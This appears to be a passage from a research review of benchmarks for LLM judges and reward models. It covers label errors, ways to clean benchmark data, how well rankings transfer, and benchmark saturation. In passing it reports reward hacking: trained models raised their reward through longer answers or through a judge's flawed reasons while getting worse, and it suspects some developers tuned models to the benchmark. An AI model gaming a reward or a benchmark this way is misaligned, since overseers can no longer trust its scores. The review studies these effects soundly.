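Chat is the only domain with a large increase on Hard. In one chat item, the user asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The answer labeled right is a single sentence that restates the task and names a technique, without any code. The answer labeled wrong explains the steps and provides a working program. A judge that prefers the program is correct, but RM-Bench counts this as a mistake, which makes the judge look biased toward long, formatted answers.

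The labeling error comes from how RM-Bench varies style. Land and Bikel found that the condensed version of a right answer was often too short to be useful. A longer answer with a small planted error can then be better. In mathematics, a short answer still contains the result, so condensing it does much less harm.

The table omits the worst cases, 27 items on which every generative model rejected the label. The researchers set these aside, read them, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. Fifteen of the 27 came from RM-Bench's Chat Hard, and all 15 were among those judged mislabelled.

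These errors tend to raise the scores of judges that favor short answers. A high score on Chat Hard can therefore mean that a judge isn't misled by style, that it penalizes detail, or that it has learned the benchmark's labels.

On RewardBench, the detector flagged about 9% of items both in Chat and in the harder section, Chat Hard. Leaving out items on which the models were unanimous raises the figures to 13% for Chat and 10% for Chat Hard. The increase is larger for Chat because it has many more of those items.

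Label errors in RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard sections have different sources. For the flagged Chat items, RewardBench's builders paired answers from a model with a high overall win rate and a model with a low one, and labelled the first model's answer as better. The label is wrong when the stronger model gives the worse answer. Some Chat Hard labels depend on scores from GPT-4, which sometimes gave a higher score to a longer answer that contained a factual error. Of the 45 pairs labelled this way, 8 (17.8%) were highly suspicious, compared with 4.0–6.7% in the groups taken from LLMBar, whose builders checked and edited pairs by hand.

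Difficult questions don't necessarily have more wrong labels. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of multiple-choice versions of competition mathematics problems at each of the five difficulty levels. The answers came from an established collection, and the difficulty was in the problems themselves.

Even so, reusing existing answers can carry over old errors. One JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but an earlier benchmark had marked 198.7 as correct when it expanded the options. JudgeBench copied the mistake, and neither answer in its pair is right. The detector flagged 14% of the items it analysed in JudgeBench's knowledge section.

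### RankJudge's audit and its 5% cut

Tang and colleagues looked for label errors in RankJudge by reading 120 of the 703 pairs of conversations that some of their 21 judges got right and others got wrong. They found problems in 17 pairs. In some, the label did not fit the conversations, for example because the supposedly better one also had a flaw. In others, the flaw could belong to more than one of the benchmark's categories. They removed these 17 pairs. Because the problems were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest, they also removed the hardest 5% of the rest, another 34 pairs.

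The audit probably exaggerates how concentrated the label problems are among hard pairs. The people checking the labels could see every judge's verdict, and were instructed to start with the pairs that nearly all judges missed and to skim those where the judges agreed with the label. So they were more likely to notice a problem in a hard pair than in an easy one.

It is also unclear how the researchers chose the 120 pairs. In the main text they describe a uniform random sample, but in the appendix they say that annotators worked through pairs already suspected of being noisy. If the sample was random, a problem rate of 14% implies about 83 more bad pairs among the 583 that nobody read. Removing 34 pairs would leave at least 49 of them, or 7.5% of the final benchmark. If the sample was weighted towards suspicious pairs, the number is lower.

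A training experiment provides a second piece of evidence. Tang and colleagues sorted the unaudited pairs by difficulty and drew 100 from the hardest fifth, 100 from the next fifth and 100 from the remaining three-fifths. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each set and tested it on pairs that had passed the audit. The model trained on the easiest set scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest.

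Wrong labels would produce this result, but so would difficulty, because a small model may learn little from examples far beyond its ability even if every label is right. The test pairs also exclude the problem cases, which were mostly hard, so the remaining pairs probably resemble the easier training sets more closely.

Of the 34 pairs removed for difficulty, 23 share one of the seven kinds of flaw: the assistant answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. The same flaw accounts for 11 of the 17 problem pairs in the audit. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification is debatable, which would explain the poor labels. But noticing that the assistant should have asked is also a skill, and some of the 23 pairs may have tested it well. Weaker judges in the study often mistook this flaw for evasion.

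Removing these pairs hardly changes the overall ranking. When the researchers put them back, the rank correlation with the published ranking was at least 0.997, and the same ten judges stayed at the top. The researchers attribute this to good automatic checks and a robust rating method. Another reason is that they removed so few pairs. Nearly all the judges also miss the hardest pairs, so restoring them raises few judges' scores.

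The 34 pairs make up only 5% of the pairs left after the audit but a quarter of the hardest fifth, so a separate ranking on a hard subset would be more sensitive to them.

Label errors can also change a ranking when most judges or models score near the maximum, because strong models make so few real mistakes that a small number of bad questions can change their order. Truong and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the invalid questions were revised.

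### Discarding, relabelling or reporting both

Discarding the hardest items takes little work, but it removes correctly labelled items along with mislabelled ones, and those correctly labelled items may be the only ones that separate the best judges. Keeping every item preserves the benchmark's difficulty but rewards judges for agreeing with wrong labels.

A builder can do better by looking at which judges miss an item as well as how many. An item whose label only the five best of 21 judges match is probably sound, while one whose label only the five worst match is probably mislabelled. Land and Bikel's detector would separate the two. But automatically discarding flagged items raises the scores of judges that agree with the strong models, and it could remove an item on which a new judge is right and the established ones are all wrong.

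Human review avoids much of this circularity, particularly if the reviewers don't see the judges' verdicts. But human review is slow, so the detector is most useful for deciding which items to review first. Reviewers should also check some unflagged items, since the detector misses many errors.

A full review takes a lot of work. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. Only 668 passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for the others that seemed repairable, and a further group of experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

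Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. The original scores had therefore understated what the models could do. However, the reviewers used models' answers as supporting evidence, which could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give and produced some of the gain.

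Correcting a judge benchmark can take more than reversing a label. The hawk item has no right answer to choose, so a builder has to replace an answer or drop the pair. Reversing the label on the array item would correct the verdict, but the long, formatted answer would then be the right one, so the item would no longer test whether a judge can resist style. To keep testing that, the builder would have to rewrite the short answer to include a working program. Zhai and colleagues similarly accept a repair only if the question still tests what it was meant to test.

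Once the review is done, publishing scores on both the original and the cleaned subset takes little extra work and shows readers whether the ranking depends on the disputed items. If the judges keep the same order, as in RankJudge, readers can use the ranking without settling every disputed label. The builder should also fix and name each version, because scores from different cuts are not directly comparable, and Tang and colleagues recalculate their cut whenever the set of judges changes.

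A benchmark can put uncertain items in a separate group, as *HLE-Verified* does, so that they don't affect the main score but remain available for later review. Items with labels known to be wrong are also useful, because a judge that agrees with these wrong labels unusually often, as the Skywork model did, may have learned the benchmark's labels. The judge's developers should then check whether its training data contain the benchmark's items.

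## Whether a hard subset's ranking carries over and lasts

A ranking of judges on a hard subset is of little use unless it also holds on other material and in practice. It also becomes less useful over time, because judges improve until the items no longer separate them.

### Rankings on other benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran the same seven judges on six benchmarks and ranked the judges on each by position-consistent accuracy. The rank correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.87, where 1 means the judges come in the same order on both and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, with the highest value between JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, which share much of their material.

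Much of this agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak judges, as the position-consistent accuracies on two of the benchmarks show. The full JudgerEva figures include the reworded and lengthened versions of its items.

| Judge | JudgerEva, full | JudgerEva, Hard-Constructed | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 71.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 62.6% | 66.4% |
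| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 65.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 38.8% | 35.7% |

The three weakest judges rank in the same order on JudgerEva and JudgeBench. Among the other four, both Claude models beat both Gemini models on JudgerEva but lose to both on JudgeBench, so the two benchmarks would lead to opposite choices between Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rank correlation between the benchmarks is 0.71 for all seven judges but −0.6 for the top four. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in the top-ranked judge to the benchmarks' content. JudgeBench emphasises reasoning, mathematics and coding, while JudgerEva has equal numbers of four kinds of planted fault.

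The ranking on Hard-Constructed is a little closer to JudgeBench's, with a correlation of 0.82, but Sonnet still comes first. With so few judges, a few changes in rank account for the difference between 0.71 and 0.82.

Li and colleagues also find that rankings by type of error carry over only in part. JudgeBench doesn't label its errors by type, so they used its knowledge section as a stand-in for invented facts and its reasoning section for reversed logic. Published scores on these sections have rank correlations with JudgerEva of about 0.74 and 0.94, respectively. None of the other five benchmarks has a stand-in for overclaims or omissions. This gap is serious for omissions because, on JudgerEva, the judges best at spotting invented facts tend to be the worst at spotting omissions (−0.86).

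Feng and colleagues compared SAGE with two labelled benchmarks across 13 judges. Instability on SAGE had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar's Adversarial pairs and 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2. The LLMBar comparison used SAGE's Easy set, because the answers in LLMBar's pairs differ fairly clearly in quality. The RewardBench 2 comparison used 599 questions that SAGE had taken from RewardBench 2, so it tests whether consistency tracks accuracy on the same questions, not whether a ranking carries over to new ones. The judges' rankings on SAGE's Easy and Hard sets correlate at 0.89.

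Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report even higher correlations in *RewardBench 2*. Across 17 reward models, scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench and 0.96 with RM-Bench. But they had trained three of the 17 on reversed preferences, and these scored far below the rest. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 and 0.78.

All these samples are small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.87 among seven judges runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. For a correlation of 0.80 among 13 judges, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.94. Even these intervals depend on treating the judges as a random sample, although several come from the same model families.

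### Picking answers and training models

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in two common uses.

One use of reward models is picking the best of several answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the answers a reward model chose had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

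The researchers deliberately chose a weak model. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing between those answers mattered much less, and results on the seven tests no longer correlated well even with one another. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies where choosing well makes a large difference.

The other use is training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a model so its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Before training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the Tulu model.

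| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result when picking from 16 answers | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models produced almost equally good results, although their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The best result came from one that scored only 55.6. Very low scores predicted poor results, but above about 50, higher scores did not come with better results.

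The mismatched reward models did worse despite their high scores. Three started from a Llama model instead of a Tulu one, and two learned from preferences on a different set of prompts. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best of the 17 at picking answers, but the model it trained reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model directly.

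Other benchmarks also predicted training results poorly. The harder benchmarks may be better than the original RewardBench at predicting how well a reward model picks answers. In the published results for the 14 reward models with normal training data, the correlation between benchmark score and success at picking answers was 0.81 for RM-Bench, 0.65 for RewardBench 2 and 0.43 for RewardBench. With only 14 models, these differences could be due to chance.

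Other research casts doubt on benchmark scores as a guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, training with those that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls RewardBench a useful but imperfect guide. In its experiments, a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable.

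A newer experiment found that two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores had very different effects when used for training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each judge was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though the scores RRM-32B gave it kept rising.

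Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain this. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Their account is plausible because a model in training can exploit a bad reason even when that reason gives the right verdict on the benchmark. But the comparison covers only two judges, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them.

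*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its ranking of reward models correlated only weakly with their results in use, at 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for PPO training. The correlations for two other personalised benchmarks were at most 0.14. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to establish whether a benchmark's ranking carries over to these uses.

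### How RewardBench filled up

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its Chat Hard section, which has 456 pairs according to *RM-R1* (2025), stayed useful longer than its Chat section. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists scores for 11 judges, most of them from 2024. The scores span less than five points on Chat (94.1% to 98.9%) and almost 14 on Chat Hard (76.1% to 89.7%). The judge with the highest Chat score, InternLM-20B-Reward, scored only 76.5% on Chat Hard.

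By May 2025, the best reward models scored close to the maximum on RewardBench, and high scores had become harder to interpret. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that the Chat Hard labels based on GPT-4's scores favour reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Malik and colleagues found that their own reward models' scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely than those of other developers' models. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

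It is less clear how far wrong labels limited the top scores. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students each relabelled the 50 items that the top ten models most often got wrong, and their majority verdict matched the original label on 98%. This suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were the models' own and not labelling errors. However, Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the Chat Hard labels they analysed. The findings may not conflict, because the 50 items came from all of RewardBench, not just Chat Hard, and one mismatch in 50 is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

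RewardBench 2 replaced RewardBench in June 2025 with 1,865 prompts in six sections. In five of them, the judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the researchers checked them for overlap with 20 common tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

Scores on Focus, the section that succeeded Chat Hard, were close to the maximum from the start. The leading reward model at launch scored 98.4% on Focus, compared with 66.3% on the section that tests precise instructions. The wrong answers in Focus respond to slightly different questions, as in LLMBar. A reward model based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 71.3% on Focus after training on one set of preferences and 93.7% after training on another, while its score on factual accuracy fell from 74.3% to 62.9%. Scores on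 a hard subset that relies on one kind of trick can therefore approach the maximum quickly once the training data teach models to recognise it.

In the two-answer version used by Lai and colleagues, scores are already close together. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 85.3% without extended reasoning, and the best judge, GPT-5, scored 93.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the four-answer version, because a judge that picks the correct answer over each wrong one 93% of the time would pick it over all three only about 80% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

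Researchers still report results on older benchmarks. *JudgePanel* (August 2026) tests its judge on benchmarks including RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, so its results can at least be compared with earlier work.

### JudgeBench since 2024

In JudgeBench's original 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored between 50.9% and 56.6%, depending on the prompt. In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* raised the reward-model record on the benchmark from 64.3% to 73.7%. In a comparison Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.8%. GPT-4o scored 51.1% in the same comparison, within its 2024 range, so the higher scores reflect better judges rather than easier scoring.

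Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer a leading model by then. On the 350 pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% and the best judge tested by Norman and colleagues scored 96.4%, so they made about 32 and 13 mistakes respectively. Bad labels may account for many of these, since Land and Bikel's detector flagged 14% of the knowledge items it analysed. JudgeBench can still separate mid-range judges, but the best ones make too few mistakes for it to rank them well.

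A subset can also become outdated because its answers no longer resemble those that judges have to evaluate. Singh and colleagues trained judges on pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems. Some pairs came from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others from stronger models, which solved about 45%. Judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions for all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions always helped. A judge's score on answers from 2024 may therefore overstate how well it handles answers from current models.

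### Keeping the ranking useful

When new judges arrive, a benchmark builder can recalculate which items are hard, as Tang and colleagues do, and use a rating model to keep old and new judges on one scale. But this method can only select from existing items. Keeping only the JudgeBench pairs that the best judge still gets wrong would leave about 13, and many of those may be mislabelled.

Generating new items restores some difficulty. On the 200 JudgerEva items with new flawed answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores fell by 17.8 points on average. The judges' rankings on the old and new versions correlated at 1.00 for invented facts, 0.91 for reversed logic and 0.84 for overclaims. The correlation for omissions was only 0.25, but the judges scored within ten points of one another on the 50 new omission items, so chance could easily reorder them.

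A builder has to run judges on the new items to find out how hard they are. GPT-4o rated the old and new flaws almost equally subtle (3.82 and 3.88 out of 5), although the new ones were much harder to detect. SAGE's check with a second writer showed that changing the writer doesn't always make items harder.

An easy subset is also worth keeping, even when good judges score close to 100% on it, because a new version of a judge may improve on hard items and get worse on easy ones, as the reweighted Gemma model did on RM-Bench. A fairly small set can reveal this. With about 300 easy items, a fall from 98% to 95% is two standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison.

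Easy items also separate weaker judges more clearly. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini score within four points of one another on JudgeBench-Pro, but their scores span 12 points on the full JudgerEva set.

Weak judges can still be useful when a developer combines verdicts from many judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used labelled items to learn how far to trust each judge and to turn the combined verdicts into probabilities. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 reward models instead of only the five most accurate lowered the average penalty for misplaced confidence from 0.013 to 0.006. A weak judge's disagreement can show that an item is uncertain, and the method can correct for a consistent bias. But the method gives almost no weight to a judge that scores at the level of guessing, so estimating trust only from very hard items could discard a judge whose verdicts on easier items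 are informative.
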